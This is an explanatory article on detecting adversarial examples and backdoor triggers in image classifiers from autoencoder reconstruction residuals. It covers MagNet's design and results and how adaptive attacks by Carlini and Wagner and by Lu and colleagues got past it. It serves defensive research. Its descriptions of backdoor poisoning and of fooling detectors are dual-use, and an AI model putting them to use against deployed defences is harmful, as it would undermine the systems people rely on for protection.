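# Detecting adversarial and backdoor inputs from the noise left after reconstruction

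## Adversarial perturbations, backdoor triggers and reconstruction

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture as a list of numbers and returns one label from a fixed set, such as digits, road signs or dog breeds. Two kinds of attack make it return a wrong label. In an adversarial attack, the attacker computes a small change to an input, called a perturbation, that makes an ordinary classifier assign the input to another class. In a backdoor attack, the attacker interferes with training so that the classifier works normally until an input contains a secret pattern, called a trigger.

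One family of defences treats adversarial perturbations and backdoor triggers alike, as something added to an ordinary input. The defender trains a second network to reproduce clean inputs, subtracts its reproduction from each new input and examines the remainder. This works only if attacked inputs leave a different remainder from inputs that are just noisy. The defence must also work when the attacker knows about the second network.

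### Computing a perturbation

Training lowers a quantity called the loss, which is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. To do this, the training program calculates how the loss responds to each of the network's weights. The same calculation can give the response to each pixel, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used it to attack. They left the weights alone and changed the pixels so that the loss went up. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is one line:

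x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the clean input, y its correct label and L the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry per pixel, which gives how fast the loss rises as that pixel's value increases. Taking the sign keeps only each entry's direction, so every pixel moves by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. In the best-known illustration, which the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints, the classifier labels a perturbed photograph of a panda as a "gibbon". There, ε was 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

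Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such small perturbations can change a network's output because networks behave almost linearly, and many tiny changes add up in a linear sum. Consider a single unit that sums n pixel values, each multiplied by a weight, where the weights have average size m. Moving every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by εmn. With n = 150,000, m = 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the shift is about 10. If each pixel instead moves by ε in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.03. Both perturbations are the same size and would look equally like static to a person.

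Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, note that classifiers get adversarial images wrong far more often than images with random noise, even when the random noise is much larger. A perturbation's effect depends on how it aligns with what the classifier is sensitive to. This is the main reason to hope that the noise left after reconstruction might be informative.

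Later attacks mostly refine the search:

- The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin and colleagues, repeats FGSM in small steps and clips the result so that no pixel strays more than ε from the original.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD), as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it, is the same loop with random starting points and a projection back into the allowed region after each step.
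- Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat the size of the perturbation as something to minimise, and search for a small one that produces the label they want.
- A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern for all images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found patterns that changed the label of 78% to 94% of unseen photographs, depending on which of six networks they attacked.

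The size of a perturbation is usually measured with a norm, which turns a list of numbers into a single number. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values. The L2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of squares. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute value. For the perturbation (0.3, 0, 0.4), these norms are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. FGSM changes nearly every pixel but keeps the L-infinity norm at ε, while a bright sticker in one corner changes few pixels but has a large L-infinity norm. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no norm matches human perception perfectly. The choice of norm also affects detection, because a detector needs one to measure the noise left after reconstruction.

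### Planting a backdoor

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) consider an ordinary situation in which someone who cannot afford to train a network pays a company to do it or downloads a finished one. A malicious trainer copies some of the training images, stamps a pattern on the copies, gives them a false label and adds them to the training set. The network learns to associate the pattern with that label through ordinary training, because the pattern predicts the label very reliably.

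On handwritten digits, the trigger could be a single bright pixel in a corner that is otherwise always dark. Gu and colleagues trained 90 such networks, one for each pair of true digit and false digit. The error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, so a customer who tests the network on clean images sees nothing wrong. The networks gave the false label to at least 99.91% of triggered digits. In a second experiment, they backdoored a road-sign detector, stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed the sign. The detector labelled the stop sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

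The attack's weak point is its false labels, which anyone looking through the training data might notice. Stamping the trigger on correctly labelled images fails by itself, because the network can already classify a picture of a bird without the trigger and so tends not to learn it. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) kept the correct labels but made the images hard to classify before stamping them, in one version by adding an adversarial perturbation. The images still look like birds to a person, but the trigger is now easier for the network to learn than the bird's features.

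*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) made the trigger harder to notice by bending the whole image slightly along a fixed, smooth warping field instead of adding a pattern. On four datasets, the warp produced the attacker's label 98.8% to 99.9% of the time. Training also included images with other, random warps and correct labels, so that only the secret warp would activate the backdoor. People asked to pick out the altered images misjudged 28% of the pictures, compared with at most 7.7% for four older kinds of trigger.

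These triggers change the image in different ways, which matters when trying to subtract them. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) describes the BadNets trigger as replacing the pixels under a mask, so the true change is large, local and in the same place every time. With WaNet, the true change is the warped image minus the original. It is close to zero in a patch of plain sky and large along every edge, so this "noise" follows the outlines of the content and differs for each picture.

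### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network with two halves. The encoder turns the input into an internal code, usually a more compact one, and the decoder approximately reconstructs the input from that code. Training minimises the difference between input and output over a set of examples. It requires no labels, and for this kind of defence it needs only clean examples.

Such a network is expected to reconstruct attacked inputs poorly because of a geometrical picture of data. A digit image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, where nearly all points look like static. The points that look like handwriting differ from each other in comparatively few ways, such as slant, stroke thickness and loop size, so they ought to lie on or near a thin curved surface, called a manifold. An autoencoder trained only on digits should learn roughly where this surface is and map points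 off it to points on it. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017), whose detector started this line of defence, presents the surface as something researchers speculate about, and adds that adversarial inputs would then lie off it with high probability. This is a reasonable guess about images, but nobody can check it directly because the exact surface is unknown.

Many of these defences use a denoising autoencoder, which Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008) introduced in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, originally to learn useful features. The network is trained to reconstruct each example from a corrupted copy. It can't do this by copying its input, because that would copy the corruption too. But it learns to remove the kind of corruption it was trained on, typically random Gaussian noise. Adversarial perturbations are a different kind, so this training alone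 doesn't guarantee that the network will remove them.

### What the residual contains

Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Let the Noise Speak*, the paper that introduced the detector NoiSec, write every input as content plus noise. The noise may be natural (the faint random variation in any recording), benign (stronger, say from a poor sensor, but with no malicious purpose) or malicious (a perturbation or a trigger). The defender never sees the two parts separately. What the defender can compute is the residual, the input minus its reconstruction:

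r(x) = x − A(x)

where A is the autoencoder. If A returned exactly the content, the residual would be exactly the noise. Shahriar and colleagues make this step with an "approximately equal" sign, and a good deal hides behind that sign. Let x be a clean input and δ the attacker's perturbation. Adding and subtracting A(x) gives

r(x + δ) = [x − A(x)] + [δ − (A(x + δ) − A(x))]

This holds for any autoencoder. The bracketed term x − A(x) is the autoencoder's error on the clean input, the residual that would remain without a perturbation. The rest is the perturbation minus whatever part of it the autoencoder reproduced. The defender sees only the sum and cannot separate the two terms without knowing x.

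Here is a three-dimensional example of what can go wrong. Suppose clean data lie near the plane of the first two axes, and the autoencoder has learned to project onto that plane by keeping the first two coordinates and setting the third to zero. Sizes are L2 norms.

| Added to the clean input (3, 4, 0.1) | Input the defender sees | Residual | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (3, 4, 0.1) | (0, 0, 0.1) | 0.1 |
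| perturbation (0.3, 0, 0.4) | (3.3, 4, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| perturbation (0.5, 0, 0) | (3.5, 4, 0.1) | (0, 0, 0.1) | 0.1 |
| benign noise (0, 0, 0.4) | (3, 4, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |

Both perturbations have size 0.5. The perturbation (0.3, 0, 0.4) raises the residual fivefold, so a detector would catch it, but the residual does not match the perturbation. It omits the 0.3, which the autoencoder copied, and its size of 0.5 is 0.4 of perturbation plus 0.1 of the autoencoder's own error. The perturbation (0.5, 0, 0) runs along the plane, so the autoencoder copies all of it. The residual is then identical to the clean one, and no analysis of the residual can find the perturbation. Benign noise that points off the plane leaves exactly the same residual as the attack that the detector would catch.

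Purification, where the defender classifies the reconstruction and rejects no inputs, has the same weakness. It removes the 0.4 from one attack but leaves the other unchanged.

A defender can reply that moving along the true surface only leads to another natural input. If a perturbation turns a 3 into a well-formed 8, then 8 is the correct label. Under Meng and Chen's definition, an input that could occur naturally is not adversarial even if the classifier gets it wrong. But the autoencoder only approximates the true surface. A network that can reproduce whiskers and leaves can also reproduce a lot of detail that does not belong in a natural picture. Tightening the network so that it copies less raises its error on clean pictures, so the designer has to trade off the two brackets.

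The autoencoder's own error also has structure. Meng and Chen subtract the original clean digits from attacked digits that their autoencoder has cleaned up, and show that the remainder has the shape of the digits.

### Setting the alarm

The simplest detector measures the size of the residual, called the reconstruction error, and flags the input if that exceeds a threshold. The defender has no example attacks, so they must use clean data to set the threshold. They hold out some clean inputs from the autoencoder's training, decide what share of these they can tolerate flagging (the false positive rate), and choose the lowest threshold that stays within that rate. With 1,000 clean inputs and a permitted rate of 1%, the threshold is just above the eleventh-largest reconstruction error, so ten inputs exceed it.

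Whether a 1% false positive rate is low enough depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a service handles a million inputs a day and 100 of them are malicious. A detector that catches 90% of attacks at that rate raises about 90 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones. The 1% rate also holds only for inputs like the ones the defender set aside. If the cameras get dirty, benign noise goes up and so do the false alarms.

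Because each threshold gives a different trade-off, researchers often report the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors but can be misleading when deploying them. If 90% of clean inputs score low, the other 10% are noisy and score very high, and every attack scores in between, the AUROC is 0.9. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold falls among the scores of the noisy clean inputs, so the detector catches no attacks.

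The choice of clean inputs matters just as much. Distinguishing attacks from noise-free images is much easier than distinguishing them from images with benign noise of the same size, because almost any added noise enlarges the residual.

### Two kinds of knowledge

Security researchers grade attackers by what they know: white-box for full access, black-box for none, grey-box for something in between. With a detector in place there are two things to know about, the target classifier and the detector, and authors attach the labels to different ones. Meng and Chen assume that the attacker always knows the classifier completely; their three labels describe knowledge of the defence, with grey-box meaning everything except its trained parameters. Shahriar and colleagues use white-box for an attacker with full access to the classifier, and black-box for one who queries it or works from a substitute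 model. (Guo and colleagues use the terms for the defender's access to the model, which is a third meaning.)

A "white-box" result for NoiSec and a "black-box" result for MagNet can describe the same attacker, who knows everything about the classifier and nothing about the autoencoder. A reader who compares the two by label would wrongly conclude that NoiSec faced a stronger attacker.

Hiding the classifier gives it only limited protection, because perturbations carry over between networks. The universal pattern that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed for one network changed the label of more than half the images on each of the five others they tried. An attacker who also knows the detector can search for perturbations that evade it, which researchers call an adaptive attack. In the example above, an attacker who knows the plane can choose (0.5, 0, 0) deliberately, while one who knows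 only the classifier might find it by luck. With real networks, the attacker adds a term to the search that penalises a large residual. Because the autoencoder is also a neural network, the same gradient calculation can be used to fool the classifier and keep the residual small.

A backdoor attacker, by contrast, must fix the trigger during training, possibly before any detector exists. The defender can train the autoencoder later, on data the attacker never touched. Shahriar and colleagues assume the defender has kept a small, clean dataset secure for this purpose. Without it, the defence can fail unnoticed, because an autoencoder whose training images contain the trigger may learn to reproduce it.

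## How MagNet flags inputs an autoencoder reproduces badly

Meng and Chen built MagNet in 2017 as an add-on for trained classifiers. It reads only the classifier's output and doesn't change its weights. MagNet tries to repair attacked inputs that are close to clean data and rejects those that are far away. The name comes from comparing clean data to a magnet and inputs to iron particles, because a magnet pulls in nearby particles but can't move distant ones.

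Each input goes through up to three steps:

1. One or more detectors examine the input. If any of them flags it, MagNet rejects it and gives no label.
2. If none does, an autoencoder called the reformer reconstructs the input.
3. The classifier labels the reconstruction.

MagNet therefore combines rejection with purification. Clean inputs also reach the classifier as reconstructions, which costs a little accuracy.

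### Training without attacks

Meng and Chen discuss some earlier detectors that learned from examples of attacks, including a network by Metzen and colleagues trained to tell clean images from attacked ones. That network flagged many clean images when trained on weak attacks and missed weak attacks when trained on strong ones. MagNet's autoencoders avoid this problem because they train only on clean images, with squared reconstruction error as the loss.

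Meng and Chen used two standard datasets. MNIST contains grey images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats and trucks, and is much harder to classify. They trained on 55,000 digits and 45,000 photographs and kept back 5,000 clean images from each dataset to set the thresholds.

The autoencoders are tiny. One of the two for MNIST has three layers of 3-by-3 filters, with about 140 parameters in total. Each output pixel depends only on the 7-by-7 patch of input around it, so the network can at best learn what small pieces of pen stroke look like, not what a whole digit looks like. Its hidden layers hold three values for every pixel, so it doesn't compress the image. The other MNIST autoencoder, which also serves as the reformer, halves the resolution in the middle.

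The CIFAR-10 autoencoders have the same uncompressed design, which would make it easy for them to copy their input, but Meng and Chen trained them as denoising autoencoders, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.025 to pixels scaled from 0 to 1. The idea that these networks learned a thin surface of natural images is therefore only loosely accurate. They can detect a patch that looks wrong, but not an implausible photograph made up of plausible patches.

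### Measuring the reconstruction error

MagNet's simpler detector computes the reconstruction error

E(x) = ‖x − A(x)‖ₚ

where p is 1 or 2, for the L1 or L2 norm. The two norms can rank the same residuals in opposite orders. If all 784 pixels of a digit's residual are 0.01, the L1 norm is 7.84 and the L2 norm is 0.28. If one pixel is 0.9 and the rest are zero, both norms are 0.9. The L1 norm is thus better at catching faint changes spread over the whole image, and the L2 norm is better at catching a few large ones. On MNIST, Meng and Chen ran one detector with each.

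With either norm, the detector reduces the residual to a single number and discards its pattern. NoiSec, by Shahriar and colleagues, later used that pattern as its main evidence.

MagNet uses the usual threshold, the lowest that keeps false positives on held-out clean images within the permitted rate. Meng and Chen write "highest", which must be a slip, because a threshold so high that it flagged nothing would also meet that limit. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.detectors.mag_net* (2019), a version of the detector in Huawei's MindSpore library, applies the same rule.

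On MNIST, MagNet allowed each detector a false positive rate of 0.1%, or five of 5,000 clean digits. The threshold therefore depends on the handful of digits that the autoencoder reproduced worst, and a few unusually messy ones could shift it.

### Comparing the classifier's outputs

The error detector misses perturbations that leave only a small residual. Meng and Chen therefore added another detector, which runs the classifier on both the input and its reconstruction and compares the class probabilities. A clean image and its reconstruction are nearly the same, so their probabilities should be too. Meng and Chen observed that for attacked images, the probabilities could differ greatly even when the residual was small. This is plausible, because removing part of a perturbation may be enough to undo its effect.

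The measure of difference is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It builds on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares a distribution P with a reference distribution Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

This becomes infinite if Q gives zero probability to something that P allows. The Jensen-Shannon version avoids that by comparing each distribution with their average, M:

JSD(P‖Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

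With natural logarithms, the result ranges from 0 nats for identical distributions to ln 2 (about 0.693) nats for distributions that share no class.

Suppose there are two classes, and the classifier gives (0.9, 0.1) for the input and (0.2, 0.8) for its reconstruction. The average is (0.55, 0.45), and the calculation is:

- KL(P‖M) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.55) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.45) ≈ 0.293
- KL(Q‖M) = 0.2 ln(0.2/0.55) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.45) ≈ 0.258
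- JSD ≈ (0.293 + 0.258)/2 ≈ 0.275

If the reconstruction gives (0.88, 0.12) instead, the divergence is about 0.0005, more than 500 times smaller. A threshold between the two divergences, again set on clean images, would flag the first input and pass the second.

This detector has an advantage when benign noise and a perturbation leave residuals of the same size. Removing random noise should change the probabilities little, while removing an effective perturbation should change them a lot. But this detector too misses a perturbation that the autoencoder copies in full, because the input and its reconstruction then contain the same perturbation.

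### The softmax temperature

The divergence test has a numerical problem. A classifier's last layer produces one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. When one logit is much larger than the others, its probability is almost exactly 1. If the same class has by far the largest logit for both the input and the reconstruction, the two lists of probabilities are almost identical, even if the gap between that logit and the others has halved.

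Meng and Chen divide the logits lₖ by a temperature T, greater than 1, before applying the softmax:

probability of class i = exp(lᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ/T)

A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together and makes differences in the lead visible again. Here are two invented cases in which reconstruction halves the lead of one class over another:

| Lead before and after reconstruction | JSD at T = 1 | JSD at T = 10 | JSD at T = 40 |
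|---|---|---|---|
| 20, then 10 | 0.000016 | 0.018 | 0.0019 |
| 80, then 40 | about 0 | 0.0056 | 0.018 |

At T = 1 the detector would miss both. T = 10 is better for the smaller lead and T = 40 for the larger one, because too high a temperature flattens everything. Meng and Chen found the same pattern with real attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack has a setting called confidence, which is how far ahead the wrong class's logit should be before the search stops pushing it further. The lower temperature worked better against low-confidence attacks and the higher one against high-confidence attacks, so on CIFAR-10 they used two divergence detectors, at 10 and 40. (In MindSpore, the temperature is 1 unless the user changes it, which leaves the correction switched off.)

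### Reforming the inputs that pass

The reformer should leave the labels of clean images unchanged and move attacked images close to clean ones. Meng and Chen considered adding random noise to every input to try to disrupt any perturbation. They rejected this because the noise moves both clean and attacked images in random directions. An autoencoder, by contrast, has learned which direction clean images lie in.

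The reformer only needs to remove enough of the perturbation for the classifier to return to the right label, so it can work without recovering the original image. This makes it most useful against small perturbations, whose residuals are too small for the error detector to flag.

### What counts as accuracy

Meng and Chen calculate MagNet's "accuracy" differently for clean and attacked inputs. On an attacked input, MagNet succeeds if it rejects the input or if the classifier labels the reconstruction correctly. On a clean input, only a correct label counts, so rejecting the input is an error. A system that rejected everything would therefore have 100% accuracy on attacked inputs and 0% on clean ones.

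On clean MNIST digits, accuracy fell from 99.4% without MagNet to 99.1% with it. On clean CIFAR-10 photographs, it fell from 90.6% to 86.8%. This second drop, which Meng and Chen call small, raises the error rate by two-fifths, from 9.4% to 13.2%. Some of the added error comes from false alarms. Meng and Chen allowed a false positive rate of 0.5% for the error detector and 1% for each of the two divergence detectors. Since any one detector can reject an image, together they could wrongly reject up to about 2.5% of clean images. The rest of the loss probably comes from the reformer.

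These clean images were all ordinary test images. Meng and Chen did not test images with added benign noise, so their results don't show how often MagNet would reject a grainy photograph.

The assumed attacker knew everything about the classifier but nothing about MagNet's parameters. The attacks aimed for any wrong label rather than a particular one. They included DeepFool, which repeatedly steps towards the nearest boundary between classes, and a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that minimises the number of changed pixels (the L0 norm). The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Weaker" and "stronger" apply only within each dataset, because the perturbation sizes differ between the two.

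| Attack | MNIST, no defence | MNIST, MagNet | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, weaker | 96.8 | 100.0 | 46.0 | 99.9 |
| FGSM, stronger | 91.1 | 100.0 | 40.5 | 100.0 |
| BIM, L-infinity, weaker | 95.2 | 100.0 | 28.6 | 96.0 |
| BIM, L-infinity, stronger | 72.0 | 100.0 | 11.1 | 99.9 |
| BIM, L2, weaker | 86.7 | 99.2 | 18.4 | 76.3 |
| BIM, L2, stronger | 76.6 | 100.0 | 6.6 | 83.3 |
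| DeepFool | 19.1 | 99.4 | 4.5 | 93.4 |
| Carlini–Wagner, L2 | 0.0 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 93.7 |
| Carlini–Wagner, L-infinity | 0.0 | 99.8 | 0.0 | 83.0 |
| Carlini–Wagner, L0 | 0.0 | 92.0 | 0.0 | 77.5 |

The six FGSM and BIM results on MNIST are not very informative, because the undefended classifier labelled 72% to 97% of the attacked digits correctly. The Carlini–Wagner results are much more impressive, because that attack fooled the undefended classifier every time and MagNet was trained without any examples of it.

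In the FGSM and BIM rows, MagNet's accuracy never falls as the attack gets stronger, and it often rises. Its lowest accuracy on CIFAR-10, 76.3%, is against the weaker of the two L2 attacks. Only the detectors can explain this, because a larger perturbation is harder to repair but easier to detect. MagNet labels 86.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly but scores 100.0% against FGSM, so nearly all of its successes against FGSM must be rejections.

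Meng and Chen don't break these figures down into rejections and repairs. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), which proposes a rival detector, tested MagNet's detectors without the reformer. They caught 91.8% of attacked digits, at a false positive rate of 0.40%, but only 50.4% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, at 1.28%. The classifiers and the mix of attacks were different, so these results are not directly comparable with Meng and Chen's. Still, they suggest that on photographs the reformer accounts for a large part of MagNet's accuracy, and that the whole system's score of 93.7% is a poor measure of how well the residual separates attacked images from clean ones.

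MagNet is still a common baseline, for example in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026), but researchers don't all run it the same way. The review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) leaves out the reformer and allows false positive rates of 1% on MNIST and 5% on other datasets, ten times the rates Meng and Chen allowed their error detectors.

### The dip at middle strength

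To see how the reformer and detectors work together, Meng and Chen varied the confidence of the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack, which needs a larger perturbation to reach higher confidence. On CIFAR-10, the reformer handled low-confidence attacks well but got worse as confidence rose, while the detectors did poorly at low confidence and then improved. Overall accuracy stayed above 80% at every confidence level but dipped in the middle, where perturbations were too large to repair and too small to detect reliably.

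A simplified calculation gives the conditions for such a gap. Let s be the size of the perturbation, and suppose that the autoencoder reproduces a share k of it and removes the rest. The classifier can tolerate a remaining perturbation of size m. The error detector fires when the removed part is larger than t, the room between the usual clean error and the threshold. If sizes simply add up:

- the reformer succeeds when ks < m, so when s < m/k
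- the detector succeeds when (1 − k)s > t, so when s > t/(1 − k)

With m = 0.4, t = 0.9 and k = 0.4, the reformer handles perturbations up to size 1.0 and the detector starts flagging them at 1.5. Attacks between these sizes get through. If the autoencoder reproduces more of the perturbation, say k = 0.8, the gap runs from 0.5 to 4.5. Lowering the detector's threshold narrows the gap but causes more false alarms, and an attacker can widen it by finding perturbations that the autoencoder copies.

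Meng and Chen expected accuracy to dip on MNIST, but it stayed above 99% at all confidence levels. They concluded that the classifier and MagNet were strong enough to prevent the dip. But when Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained their own copy for *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, they could not reproduce the best published figures. They saw a dip on MNIST at confidence levels between 10 and 20, where up to 10% of these attacks got through. On CIFAR-10, up to 52% did. MagNet's performance evidently depends a good deal on how well its small autoencoders are trained.

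Lu and colleagues also added the two divergence detectors on MNIST, where Meng and Chen had considered them unnecessary. This kept accuracy above 96% at every confidence level of the same attack, but it lowered accuracy on clean digits from 99.13% to 97.75%, more than doubling the number of errors.

### Choosing an autoencoder at random

All of these results assume that the attacker doesn't know MagNet's parameters. Meng and Chen doubted that any defence could hold without this assumption. The reformer followed by the classifier is itself a classifier, so an attacker who knows its weights can attack it in the usual way. For such attacks to fail, the combined classifier would have to agree with human judgement almost everywhere, including on images unlike its training data, and nobody knows how to build a classifier that does.

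MagNet borrows an idea from cryptography, where a cipher's design can be public as long as the key is secret. The defender trains many autoencoders and picks one at random for each session or even each input. This is meant to stop a grey-box attacker, who knows how the defender trained the autoencoders but not which one is in use.

The autoencoders need to differ, or a perturbation that fools one will fool them all. For their experiment on CIFAR-10, Meng and Chen trained eight autoencoders with the same architecture. After three passes through the training data in the normal way, they continued for ten more with this loss:

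L(x) = Σᵢ MSE(x, Aᵢ(x)) − α Σᵢ MSE(Aᵢ(x), Ā(x))

MSE is the mean squared error, Aᵢ(x) is the reconstruction by autoencoder i, and Ā(x) is the average of the eight reconstructions. The first sum penalises bad reconstructions, and the second, which is subtracted, rewards each autoencoder for differing from the average. The number α sets the balance between them, and MagNet uses 0.2. A larger value would make the autoencoders more diverse but less accurate. With any one of the eight as the reformer, accuracy on clean photographs was about 89%, compared with 90.6% for the classifier alone.

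The published Carlini–Wagner attack could target only one network's decision, so Meng and Chen removed the detectors and attacked the classifier through the reformer. They set the attack's confidence to zero because the detectors would normally handle higher-confidence attacks. When the attacker and defender used the same autoencoder, the classifier's accuracy was 0% in seven cases and 0.1% in the eighth. When they used different autoencoders, accuracy was between 90.5% and 94.1%. When the defender chose an autoencoder at random, accuracy was just above 80%.

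That last figure is the average of one near-zero result and seven results of about 93%. It would rise to about 87% with sixteen autoencoders if nothing else changed. It also applies only to a single attempt. If MagNet draws a new autoencoder for every input, an attacker who submits the same image ten times has a 74% chance of getting the autoencoder it was made for at least once. Drawing once per session would prevent this, but an attacker whose image happened to match that session's autoencoder could then fool MagNet repeatedly.

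A more serious limitation is that each attack in the experiment targeted only one autoencoder. Meng and Chen's argument also requires that an attacker can't find a perturbation that fools all the autoencoders at once, which they did not test. The high accuracy on attacks made against a different autoencoder is encouraging, but an attacker who wants a perturbation to transfer would train several autoencoders and attack them jointly.

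Meng and Chen report that MagNet's performance "degraded sharply" when the attacker knew its parameters, and that every image they generated against a known reformer fooled it. A slide in their 2017 conference talk, *A Two-Pronged Defense against Adversarial Examples*, has the heading "Whitebox defense is not practical". They also acknowledge that MagNet may have done well only because the attacks available at the time were too weak. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (November 2017), Carlini and Wagner got past MagNet at least 99% of the time without knowing its parameters, by training their own set of autoencoders and attacking them jointly.

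## How MagNet fared against attackers who knew of it

Carlini and Wagner tested MagNet under the grey-box conditions Meng and Chen had accepted, in which the attacker knew how the defender trained the autoencoders but had never seen the ones in use.

### Attacks prepared on copies of the defence

The attacker prepared each perturbation on copies of MagNet before submitting it to the real one. Each perturbation had to produce a specific wrong label, picked at random. This is harder than producing any wrong label, which was all that Meng and Chen's tests required.

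| Dataset | Defence | Successful attacks | Mean L2 size of perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | 100% | 1.64 |
| MNIST | MagNet | 99% | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | none | 100% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | MagNet | 100% | 0.45 |

To get past MagNet, the attacker needed perturbations 37% larger on digits and 50% larger on photographs. The perturbations on photographs were tiny to begin with, though. Spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation of size 0.30 changes each value by about 1.4 of its 255 steps, and one of size 0.45 changes it by about 2. Carlini and Wagner made no effort to tune their search, so a more careful attacker could probably succeed with smaller perturbations.

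In Meng and Chen's experiment, a perturbation made for one autoencoder rarely worked on another, so they expected that choosing an autoencoder at random would help. But a perturbation that fools many of the attacker's copies at once must exploit weaknesses the copies share, and the defender's autoencoders had the same weaknesses. Choosing at random therefore helps the defender little, even with many autoencoders to choose from.

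The comparison with cryptography fails for the same reason. An attacker can learn a great deal about one autoencoder by studying others trained on the same images, while having other keys doesn't help anyone decrypt a message. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, allows a defender to keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. MagNet's random choice of autoencoder arguably meets both conditions, but the attacker didn't need to know which one it had chosen.

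In describing their test, Carlini and Wagner don't mention the training penalty that Meng and Chen used to make their autoencoders differ from one another. A collection trained with that penalty might have been harder to attack, but nobody has shown that the difference would have been large enough to matter.

### L1-based attacks by someone unaware of MagNet

Lu and colleagues tested an attacker with even less knowledge, who knew the classifier but did not know that MagNet existed, as in Meng and Chen's main experiments. They changed only how the attack measured a perturbation. The Carlini–Wagner attack keeps the L2 norm small, while the attack they used also penalises the L1 norm. The L1 penalty removes changes to pixels that matter little to the classifier and concentrates the perturbation on those that matter most.

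The L1 penalty raised the attack's best success rate from 10% to 90% on MNIST and from 52% to 80% on CIFAR-10. Lu and colleagues' copy of MagNet was weaker than the published one, but not by enough to explain the gap between the two attacks.

The L1-based perturbations were not smaller in every sense. On CIFAR-10, their average L1 norm was 2.9, compared with 3.7 for the L2 attack, but their L2 norm was 0.81, compared with 0.13. Some of their success may simply come from this larger L2 size. (The sizes printed for MNIST can't be right, because several L1 norms are smaller than the corresponding L2 norms, which is mathematically impossible.)

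Lu and colleagues then tried to strengthen MagNet. On MNIST, adding the two detectors that compare the classifier's outputs cut the L1-based attack's best success rate from 90% to 56%. Making the autoencoders much larger, with 256 filters per layer instead of 3, helped against the L2 attack, but the L1-based attack's best success rate rose to 94% on both datasets. Lu and colleagues don't explain the rise. Larger autoencoders may reproduce clean images better but also copy more of the perturbation.

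*On the Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (Hsu, Lu and colleagues, 2018), by several of the same researchers, proposed repairing MagNet with an added detector that estimates how much information the classifier's output for an input shares with its output for the reconstruction. Against the L1-based attack on MNIST, this raised MagNet's accuracy by up to 32 percentage points, from 12% to 44%. On CIFAR-10 the detector made almost no difference, and accuracy against medium-strength L1-based attacks stayed below 30%. The attacker in these tests was still unaware of any defence.

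These results undermine MagNet's original evaluation more than the grey-box test does. Meng and Chen had tried ten attacks and conjectured that their results would carry over to other attacks. Changing the norm was enough to refute this, even though the attacker knew nothing about the defence.

### When reconstruction makes the image worse

Carlini and Wagner also examined APE-GAN, a defence that resembles MagNet's reformer without the detectors. APE-GAN's reconstruction network is trained on images attacked with FGSM and rewarded for producing images that a second network can't distinguish from clean ones. This time the attacker had full access to the defence and succeeded on every image. The mean perturbation grew from 2.04 to 2.17 on MNIST and from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10.

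To find out why APE-GAN failed, Carlini and Wagner measured how far the attacked images were from the clean originals before and after reconstruction. Reconstruction was meant to undo the attack's changes, but it increased the average distance from 4.3 to 5.8. The paper doesn't name the dataset, and 4.3 matches neither of the mean perturbations above, so only the comparison between the two distances is informative.

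Purification relies on reconstruction moving an input towards the clean image it came from. Training encourages this only for inputs like those in the training set. As with a classifier, small changes to a reconstruction network's input in some directions cause large changes to its output, and an attacker with access to the network can look for those directions.

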